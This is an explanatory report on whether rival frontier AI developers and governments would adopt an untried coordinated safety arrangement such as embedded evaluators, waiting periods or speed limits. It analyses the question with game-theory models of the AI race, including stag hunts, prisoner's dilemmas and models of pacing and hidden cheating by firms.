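# Would frontier AI developers and governments adopt a coordinated safety arrangement that has never been tried?

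## The choice between racing on and a shared safety arrangement

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In 2026 the group includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in the United States, along with several companies in China. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, and their governments compete as well. A coordinated safety arrangement ("the arrangement") is a set of rules that several of these rivals accept together to lower the risk from AI. It could range from a shared testing standard to a limit on how fast anyone may advance. As of December 2026, no group of rivals has put one into practice in full.

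Support for pacing, which means slowing capability progress without stopping it so that safety work can keep up, grew quickly during the year. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories wrote that no company slows down alone because every company and country is under heavy competitive pressure not to. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, then whatever agreement with authoritarian governments proves possible. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also called for slower development, according to the Los Angeles Times'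 *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("the Accord"). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Governments can require restraint, permit it or obstruct it. Antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding, may forbid some agreements to slow down, and Amodei wants limited exemptions for safety. Washington also has reasons to keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to the AI story, and that companies and policymakers fear slowing alone would give China the lead. Each actor therefore has to weigh certain losses against gains that nobody can check in advance.

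### The options in rising order of cost

The ranking is rough, since most of the options come in mild and strict versions.

Common standards restrict a developer the least. Rivals agree on matters such as what counts as an adequate test or which incidents to report, and each keeps training as fast as before. The disagreement is mostly over who writes the standards. The Los Angeles Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told readers of Amodei's essay that a few powerful labs from one country would end up setting the rules for everyone.

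Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's work. In Amodei's plan, they would come from organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. The company would give up some privacy, but the evaluators' presence would not by itself slow development. Options that demand more of developers depend on this kind of access, because a promise to go slowly means little to a rival that cannot check it.

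Pre-release testing can add delay. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The length of the delay is heavily negotiated. President Trump's June order asked developers for a voluntary 30-day review, down from 90 days in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported on a further voluntary framework in August. A stricter version of testing, which would burden developers much more, would give a government the power to block a model it judges unsafe. Amodei now supports that too, as Common Dreams noted in *As Anthropic CEO Calls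 for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

A waiting period bars a developer, for a set time, from using a new model to help build the next one. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in November, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. The difference grows with each generation of models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) assumed for argument's sake that six more generations lie between the take-off of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about a year to eighteen months, although other research would continue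 in the meantime.

Amodei treats the waiting period as one kind of speed limit. Broader limits would slow AI progress in general. Under a checkpoint system, a developer whose model reached a defined capability threshold would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. The delay would last until the developer could produce that evidence. Governments could also cap the computing power used for training, or the use of AI in AI research, but Amodei thinks developers could get around such caps more easily, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*.

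A full pause is the most restrictive option. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and halt advanced development until Congress has written comprehensive rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

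### Four quantities in the decision

Arguments about whether developers would switch often run together several costs that behave quite differently.

The transition cost is what an actor loses by moving to the arrangement, separate from what it loses by operating under it. Lawyers have to clear the agreement, managers have to reschedule training runs, and staff have to leave other work. Anthropic gave some idea of the size of this cost when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved people to security and monitoring.

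The running cost lasts as long as the rules do. Altman, who supports pacing, said that monitoring and safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, lists the kinds of cost: money and time for testing, products that perform less well because they are safer, and lost revenue from systems the company decides not to build.

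The first-mover loss is what an actor loses if it restrains itself and its rivals do not. Its size depends on how much being ahead is worth. Askell and colleagues pointed out that companies entering a market late sometimes do better than the pioneers, because they can copy the leader's research and wait for the regulations to settle. If that held for AI, the loss would be modest, but the employees' statement and the companies' behaviour suggest that few people in the industry think it does. A developer also has more to fear from a close rival than from a distant one.

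The choice also depends on how much would be gained if everyone complied. Amodei estimates that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend). Critics of the milder options doubt they would achieve nearly that much. Häggström compares the proposal to easing off the accelerator in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the only safe option is to stop the car. If the critics are right, less demanding versions of the arrangement are easy to join but offer little benefit.

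A company's finance department can estimate the transition and running costs. The first-mover loss is harder to estimate because it depends on rivals. The gain if all comply is the least certain, because it would appear only once everyone had joined.

### Three senses of "no precedent"

A tested precedent is an earlier arrangement of the same kind whose results people have seen. A proposal's lack of one can mean any of three things.

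"Never been tried" may mean that nobody has tried the arrangement in AI, as with industry-wide embedded evaluators. Amodei models them on banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. Banking therefore offers a record to study, but it is unclear whether its lessons apply to AI companies, whose products change every few months.

"Never been tried" may mean that nobody has done it anywhere. A mandatory waiting period on AI research comes close to being untried in this sense, because few industries have had a product that helps to design its own replacement. The nearest thing to a trial is Anthropic's 14-day wait, which the company announced as an experiment only on 30 November 2026.

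"Never been tried" may also mean never tried at this scale. Governments already test some developers' models before release, on voluntary terms. No arrangement has yet bound all the leading rivals, in several countries, with this much money at stake. Small trials are of limited help, because a company that keeps a waiting period alone can learn what it loses by waiting but not what happens when its competitors wait too.

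### Two games and a worked example

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, has two standard models for this situation. Both use the concept of an equilibrium, where no actor would gain by changing only its own behavior.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. If the game is played once, its only equilibrium is for both to defect. The name comes from a story about two suspects who each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whether or not the other confesses, but would both be better off if both kept quiet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story to explain a game that the researchers Flood and Dresher had already tested in 1950 by having two colleagues play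 it 100 times in a row.

In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, and not otherwise. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag without help gets nothing. The game has two equilibria, both hunting stag and both hunting hare, and which one the hunters reach depends on how much they trust each other.

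Journalists usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios did in its account of the July statement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds the same structure in the case for racing, but disputes that case, arguing that racing raises the danger and provokes rivals to race too. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination game, in which everyone wants a common standard and disagrees only about whose to use. If that classification is right, the least and most demanding options on the list pose different problems, and success with common standards is weak evidence that a speed limit would follow.

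In a simple example, two developers each choose once whether to switch to the arrangement or race on. In each cell, the first figure is the developer's payoff and the second is its rival's. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured these payoffs, and only their order and rough proportion matter.

| | Rival switches | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer switches | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Developer races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

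This is a stag hunt. Against a rival who switches, switching pays 4 and racing 3; against a rival who races, switching pays 0 and racing 2. (In the simplest telling a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, whereas racing here pays 3 or 2. Skyrms (2003), in *The Stag Hunt*, counts such variants under the same name, since the tension between risk and mutual benefit remains.)

If the rival switches with probability *p*, switching is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Switching is therefore the better choice only if *p* is greater than 2/3. A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so sets *p* at one half, will race, even though both would be better off switching together.

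Askell and colleagues give the general rule that cooperating is the better choice if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*, where *p* is the probability that the other side cooperates. The payoffs are *a* for joint cooperation, *b* for cooperating alone, *c* for defecting against a cooperator and *d* for joint defection. In a stag hunt, the threshold for *p* is (*d* − *b*) divided by the sum of (*d* − *b*) and (*a* − *c*). The first-mover loss, *d* − *b*, is 2 here, and the advantage of joining a willing partner over exploiting one, *a* − *c*, is 1. The threshold can be high even when joint switching is much better than joint racing, if staying out while the rival switches is nearly as good as joining it.

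An untried arrangement differs from a familiar one in two ways, considered separately here. In the first case, the transition takes 0.5 off a switching developer's payoff, whatever its rival does. In the second, the arrangement works with probability 0.75 and otherwise yields only 1 to each side, so joint switching is worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25 on average. The payoffs from racing stay at 3 and 2 in both cases.

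| Version | Both switch | Switching alone | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Transition cost of 0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.83 |
| Works with probability 0.75 | 3.25 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Both changes | 2.75 | −0.5 | none |

Either change alone makes the stag hunt harder. With both, joint switching is worth 2.75, still more than the 2 from joint racing. But staying out while the rival switches is worth 3, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. No amount of trust can fix this, so the payoffs have to change. If a government fined a developer 0.5 for staying out once its rival had joined, the game would be a stag hunt again, with a threshold of about 0.91.

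The result depends on confidence that the arrangement will work. With the same transition cost and no fine, the game stays a stag hunt as long as the chance of the arrangement working is above 5/6. Below one half, both sides do better racing than switching together, which game theorists call Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game of this kind, in which two players who both cut corners in a single round earn 2 each and two careful players earn 1 each. But cutting corners builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two careful players can expect 59 each, while two who cut corners can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of survival, so cutting corners leaves both worse off once the risk of losing everything passes about 13%. Two people who agree on every other number can still disagree about which game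 the companies are in if one puts the danger at 5% and the other at 20%.

The example leaves out repeated interaction and additional players. Real developers meet again and again, so they can build trust and punish cheating, and Askell and colleagues warn that one-shot games tend to be too pessimistic for this reason. They add that very rapid progress would make the race more like a one-shot game. There are also more than two developers. If a developer has five rivals who decide independently, and one holdout is enough to spoil the arrangement, each rival must be about 92% likely to switch for the chance of all five switching to reach two thirds.

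### Four views of the outcome

Four views about what companies and governments will do emphasize different parts of this calculation. The first is that no rival will move first, because rivals trust each other too little and would lose too much if they held back alone. The second is that shared danger makes restraint self-enforcing, since an actor that believes the race could ruin everyone, itself included, has little to gain from continuing. The third, more cautious view is that companies and governments will commit to the whole arrangement only after trials have shown which parts work. The fourth is that the arrangement is not worth adopting, because its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits even if every rival complied.

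## The view that no rival will move first

People who hold this view expect that every frontier developer would welcome the arrangement if its rivals joined, but that none will join first. The first company to join would lose ground within months and bear that loss alone, while everyone, including the rivals that overtake it, would share whatever safety its restraint provides. Nobody could show afterwards that the restraint had prevented anything. Supporting the July statement, Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", as Shivam reported in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. The argument applies even to developers whose managers are all frightened of what they are building, because it does not depend on greed or carelessness.

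### What a developer stands to lose

Askell and colleagues describe several advantages of being first. The leader can patent its methods or keep them secret, and customers who have built on its product find it expensive to leave. It can also secure chips, data and researchers before they become scarce. Investors add to the pressure to move fast. Axios called the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and reported that a record third of American wealth is now in shares, in a market that depends heavily on AI. An executive who announced a slowdown would have to explain it to investors who had paid for fast growth, and the company would still have to pay for its data centres.

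Even a short delay could leave a developer far behind its rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three developers racing through a period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that puts half its computing power into capability research finishes in 18 months, while one that puts in a quarter takes 22.1 months. The difference is only about four months because computing power keeps growing, so the slower developer has more of it for the later work. But progress speeds up so sharply towards the end that, by Gan's equations, the slower developer would be less than halfway up the capability scale on the day its rivals finished. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose several other inputs for illustration.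 But in any race that accelerates like this, a small lag in time becomes a large gap in capability near the end.

### A race that the cautious lose

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such pressure affects safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

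A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous by *ε*. Teams stop cutting when these two effects balance, at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, they choose complete safety.

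With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team settles on a safety level of 0.5, which gives an even chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.25 per team. If both chose complete safety, each team's expected payoff would double to 0.5. But a team that moved to complete safety alone would win only one time in eight, which would halve its expected payoff to 0.125. Trust would not solve this prisoner's dilemma, because a team whose rival is already committed to complete safety does best by cutting its own level to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff to 0.54.

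When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. A runner-up that trails by *Δ* can overtake only by being *Δ* less safe than the leader, and it has no incentive to do so as long as the leader's safety is no higher than *Δ*/*e*. A leader who is 0.1 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) can therefore stay ahead only with a safety level of 0.1 or lower, which means at least a 90% chance of disaster.

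With *μ* = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Throughout the table, adding teams raises the risk and reducing enmity lowers it. But if skill counts for much more than corner-cutting and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. Doubling *μ* to 2, so that skill counts for more, lowers the risk for two bitter teams from 67% to 42% when they know everything about each other.

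Knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous, which complicates the design of the arrangement. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two mildly hostile teams are perfectly safe while they don't know their capabilities, but face roughly even odds of disaster once they do. An embedded evaluator who told rivals how close they were to each other might therefore make the race worse, while one who confirmed only that each was taking the agreed precautions would not. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

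The model also assumes that teams choose once, separately, and with no way to make a binding agreement, a limitation that its more pessimistic readers tend to overlook. Armstrong and colleagues say that teams might coordinate to escape the equilibrium. Their result explains why no team would slow down alone, but leaves open whether they would all sign a binding agreement.

### When cutting corners spreads

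Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams calculate, whereas Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume that they imitate. In their evolutionary model, developers meet in pairs and, over time, copy whatever conduct has been earning more. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability *p*. When the final prize is close, and large enough to dwarf any earnings along the way, safe conduct is better for everyone if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but it spreads reliably only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone, where unsafe conduct spreads even though everyone would be better off being safe. If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the zone runs from a 33% to a 78% risk of losing everything.

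Suppose an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% risk of losing its winnings. Let the prize be worth 1 per round to a safe developer that wins it alone. Two safe developers share the prize and average 0.5 each, while two unsafe developers average 0.3 each. If only one developer is safe, it gets nothing and its unsafe rival averages 0.6. Each developer therefore does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, even though two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones.

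At the upper end of the zone, where the risk is above two thirds, a developer no longer gains by cutting corners against a careful rival, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Even there, at a risk of 70%, a developer should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 82% likely to be careful too.

Han and colleagues also tested a strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival's last move, which often sustains cooperation in repeated games. It does not help when the prize is near, because one slow round is enough to lose the race. More competitors widen the zone, since a single reckless developer can beat all the careful ones. The zone's boundaries do not change if the setback also hits the other racers.

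This argument depends heavily on the assumption that a careful developer gets nothing even when its reckless rival fails. If the careful developer could win the prize in those cases, it would average 0.6 against a reckless rival in the example above, twice what it would get by being reckless too. Whether it could depends on the kind of failure. A company can profit from a competitor's product recall, but it would gain nothing from a catastrophe that ruined the whole industry.

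The time scale matters just as much. When the prize is far off, most developers in the model end up acting safely, and sometimes they are more careful than is good for them. The case for pessimism is therefore strongest if developers believe the prize is near, and the July statement suggests that many of their employees think a rapid acceleration could be close.

Experiments give this view some support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analyses how 338 people played the corner-cutting game described earlier, in which unsafe choices move a player ahead faster. Depending on the version, the risk of losing everything could rise as high as 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when this maximum was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held, and players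 were no more careful at 90% than at 60%.

In a later exploratory analysis, the researchers found that players reacted to each other. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was weaker. The researchers warn against treating these findings as proof of cause and effect. If these findings hold up, they support the pessimists' expectation that one player's carelessness provokes another's. But players were also more likely to switch to safe development after a rival had played safe, so a developer that went first might find some followers.

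### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate: more trust that rivals will cooperate, larger gains from joint cooperation, smaller losses from cooperating alone, smaller gains from exploiting a cooperative rival, and a worse outcome from a race in which nobody cooperates. In the payoffs used earlier, this means raising *p*, *a* or *b*, or lowering *c* or *d*.

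Trust has improved a little. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly endorsed the July statement, according to Shivam, so each has heard the other say that developers may need to slow down. But endorsing a request to the government requires almost no sacrifice, and Askell and colleagues emphasize disclosing companies' actions as well as their intentions. They also point out that both trust and distrust can be self-reinforcing.

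How far a developer falls behind by cooperating alone depends heavily on the measure. Sharing test results would hardly slow it down at all. A 14-day wait causes more delay, but Anthropic moved first and adopted one without a matching promise from anyone. The view that no rival will move first is more plausible for demanding measures such as a checkpoint system, where the delay has no fixed end. Going alone may also achieve less. In Gan's model, when one developer adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow down only part of the way.

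The gain from exploiting a cooperative rival is largest when the leaders are close together. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of competitors would be to encourage teams to merge. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2018. It said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) before OpenAI did. Such a promise removes the gain from racing if the company agrees that its rival is ahead and safety-conscious.

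The remaining two factors, the gain from joint restraint and the harm from a general race, depend on how dangerous developers believe the race to be. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and about 4% under a common rule. A developer that believed those figures would have strong reason to want the rule, but it would still have a reason to let others obey it first.

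Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which badly want to reach the market early, do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Regulation could make a switch more likely, because a rule that binds every developer on the same day does not need a first mover. Neither does a conditional commitment, which takes effect only if named others make it too. The pessimists can reply that governments have foreign rivals too, and that an untried rule may meet resistance for reasons unrelated to rivalry.

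### How much depends on winner-takes-all

Some economists are more pessimistic still. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off, and that splitting the same resources among more firms moves money from safety to speed. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, goes further and argues that advanced AI is much harder to coordinate on than nuclear weapons were. That preliminary paper carries less weight. One of its assumptions is that each side always does better by defecting, which is the point in dispute. Its main recent example is the build-up of drones by Russia and Ukraine, but countries at war are a poor guide to how companies whose employees sign joint statements would act.

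Most of this pessimism rests on the assumption that the winner takes all, or nearly all. In the Armstrong model, teams that do not mind losing to each other choose complete safety. Gan found similarly that removing the contest for commercial leadership, while each developer still counted only its own share of the danger, closed more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. The figure depends on the order in which Gan removes these two causes of the gap. Averaging over both orders lowers it to 65%, or to 44% if the danger at full speed is 25%. Gan also set the strength of the contest at whatever level would make developers race at the assumed speed, rather than measuring it. If real developers race because they doubt the danger, the calculation wrongly counts their doubt as competition for commercial leadership.

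AI may well have no single winner. Askell and colleagues note that the race may have no finishing line, only a continuing effort to stay ahead, and Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap with American ones. If followers can catch up quickly, losing the lead is less disastrous, but close competition also gives each developer more reason to hurry. In Gan's model, that pressure would disappear only in the extreme case where every developer published its findings at once and nobody could get ahead, whereas real releases are late and incomplete.

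Developers could also agree to share the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added this option to the Armstrong model. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away a large part of any enormous profits from AI, and the promise takes effect only if every competitor signs. In the earlier case of two bitter teams with *μ* = 1 that will learn each other's capabilities once the race begins, the chance of disaster without a clause is 67%, and each team can expect one sixth of the value of the prize. If both pledge the whole prize to good causes, neither cares who wins, so neither skimps on safety. Signing is therefore worthwhile for any team that values donating the prize more than one sixth as much as keeping it. Bova and colleagues found that the incentive to sign generally grows as the race becomes more dangerous.

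Enforcement is the weak point, because a company that had just won such a prize might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Rivals who expected that would discount its promise and keep racing.

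## The view that shared danger makes restraint self-enforcing

Some people think an agreement to limit AI development could hold without the court that a windfall clause needs, because anyone who broke it would suffer too. If a race could end in a disaster that ruins every developer, each has a selfish reason to hold back for as long as its rivals do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. According to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) applies similar reasoning to governments and argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States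 and China.

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model share a danger and still cut corners, but they choose only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, and ask when the firms would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and society's readiness, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike at any time, but only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and its rate (the hazard) tends to rise with the firm's distance above it. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the existing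 AI stays risky until the threshold catches up.

Until a disaster occurs, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits of exp(*αA* − *βB*), where *α* measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and *β* how much it loses from its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow if they advance together. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*, and a disaster permanently ends the profits of both. The firms ignore any other harm from a disaster, so a company that cared about the rest of the world would be more willing to slow down than these firms are.

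The two outcomes of most interest are joint racing, where both firms move at speed 1, and joint pacing, where both move along the safety threshold at speed *g*. If one firm is ahead, pacing requires it to wait for the other to catch up.

The hazard rises during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give joint racing from the safety threshold the same value as it has under the actual, rising hazard. If *R* is the value of joint racing divided by a firm's current profits, the effective hazard is 1/*R* − (*r* − *α* + *β*).

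Which outcomes are possible depends on how this number compares with two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not racing regardless of circumstances |

When two firms race instead of pacing, each gains 1 − *g* in speed, and each unit of joint progress raises their profits at the rate *α* − *β*. Below the lower cutoff, this extra growth is worth the danger even when both firms take part. The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival always races. Slowing to speed *g* reduces that firm's growth by (1 − *g*)*α*, and if the hazard is higher than that, a brief slowdown is worthwhile even without the rival's cooperation. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)*β*, so it exists only because each firm's progress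 hurts the other's profits.

### How both firms can prefer pacing and still race

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 1/2 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The hazard lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so both outcomes are possible.

Suppose the firms start level, on the safety threshold. If they pace together, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 and they discount future profits at a rate of 3, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 times the current rate of profit. If they race together, profits grow at a rate of 1, but the hazard adds 0.9 to the discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345 times the current rate. Racing is certain to end in disaster eventually, but pacing is worth only 16% more because these firms discount the future so heavily.

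Now suppose one firm is on the threshold and the other is 0.1 behind, which gives the leader profits 35% higher than its rival's. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, during which the leader earns profits worth (1 − e^−0.6)/3 = 0.150. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and its remaining profits are worth e^−0.6 × 0.345 = 0.189. Slowing down therefore earns the leader a total of 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing at once. If the rival instead joins in pacing once it has caught up, the leader's remaining profits are worth 0.220 and its total rises to 0.370.

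The leader is therefore in a stag hunt, in which each firm wants to slow down only if the other does. A follower races to catch up whether or not it would then slow down, so the leader can't tell which its rival will do until the two are level. If each firm expects the other to race forever, both will, though they would prefer to slow down together.

However, the leader doesn't need much confidence to try slowing down. By the same figures, slowing down is the better choice if the leader sees more than about a 17% chance that its rival will join, compared with 67% in the opening stag hunt example. The threshold is lower because the leader loses little by being wrong. It sees at once that its rival has kept racing, and it can speed up again.

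The confidence a leader needs that its rival will join rises steeply with the size of the lead, from about 7% for a lead of 0.05 to 48% for a lead of 0.2. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead, whose profits are at least 2.4 times its rival's, would keep racing even if it were sure that its rival would join. Although close races are the most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, they are the easiest to slow here because neither firm has much of a lead to give up.

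Whether shared danger produces restraint also depends on timing. With the same constant hazard, two firms level with each other will pause to let safety catch up only if they are less than about 0.06 ahead of it. If they race from the threshold, they pass that point in 0.12 units of time, about a ninth of the average time to disaster. After that, both firms do better to keep racing, however frightened they are, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

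Safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that moves only as fast as safety allows gives up less when safety advances quickly. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8. A constant hazard of 0.9 is then above both, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. A higher hazard also favours pacing. Greater patience can too, because patient firms give more weight to the severe risks late in a race.

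Firms can also use the threat of a race to restrain each other. Each paces for as long as the other does, and races forever after any breach. When the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, this threat is credible, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. So the expectation of racing that can trap two firms in a race can also hold them to a slower pace once they have reached it. Under some conditions, patient firms can do even better by taking turns to develop.

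### When progress is hidden

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not see a breach until well after it starts. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, *L*, between building a model and deploying it. Only deployment makes the model profitable, risky and visible to the other firm. A firm that breaks its promise can therefore race unseen for *L* and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Its rival then starts racing too, but never closes the gap.

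How long a lag can pacing survive? Take the same numbers, with a constant hazard of 0.9, and count from the day the cheat deploys the first of its secretly built models. Until the rival's reaction reaches the market, the cheat's profits grow at *α* − *βg* = 1.5. Discounting and the hazard together take off 3.9, a net decline of 2.4, so this stretch is worth (1 − e^−2.4*L*)/2.4. Afterwards both firms race, and the rest is worth e^−2.4*L*/2.9. Cheating is therefore worth

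*B*(*L*) = 1/2.4 − e^−2.4*L* × (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) = 0.4167 − 0.0718 × e^−2.4*L*.

Pacing is worth 0.4. Cheating is worth the same when e^−2.4*L* = 0.232, which gives *L* = 0.61. If the lag is longer, a firm does better by cheating.

The numbers are illustrative, so 0.61 units of time can't be turned into months. In terms of profit, pacing fails in this example once a cheat could come out of hiding earning about 2.5 times as much as its rival. The same calculation for other constant hazards gives:

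| Hazard | Joint pacing | Joint racing | Largest lead a leader would give up | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.400 | none | none |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.333 | any | any |

Two firms that face a hazard of 0.6 would both gain from pacing, but they need detection about seven times as fast as firms that face 0.9. If secrecy delays detection at all, racing by both firms remains an equilibrium even when the hazard is high. Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test for this result, which doesn't require every threat to be credible. They suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay.

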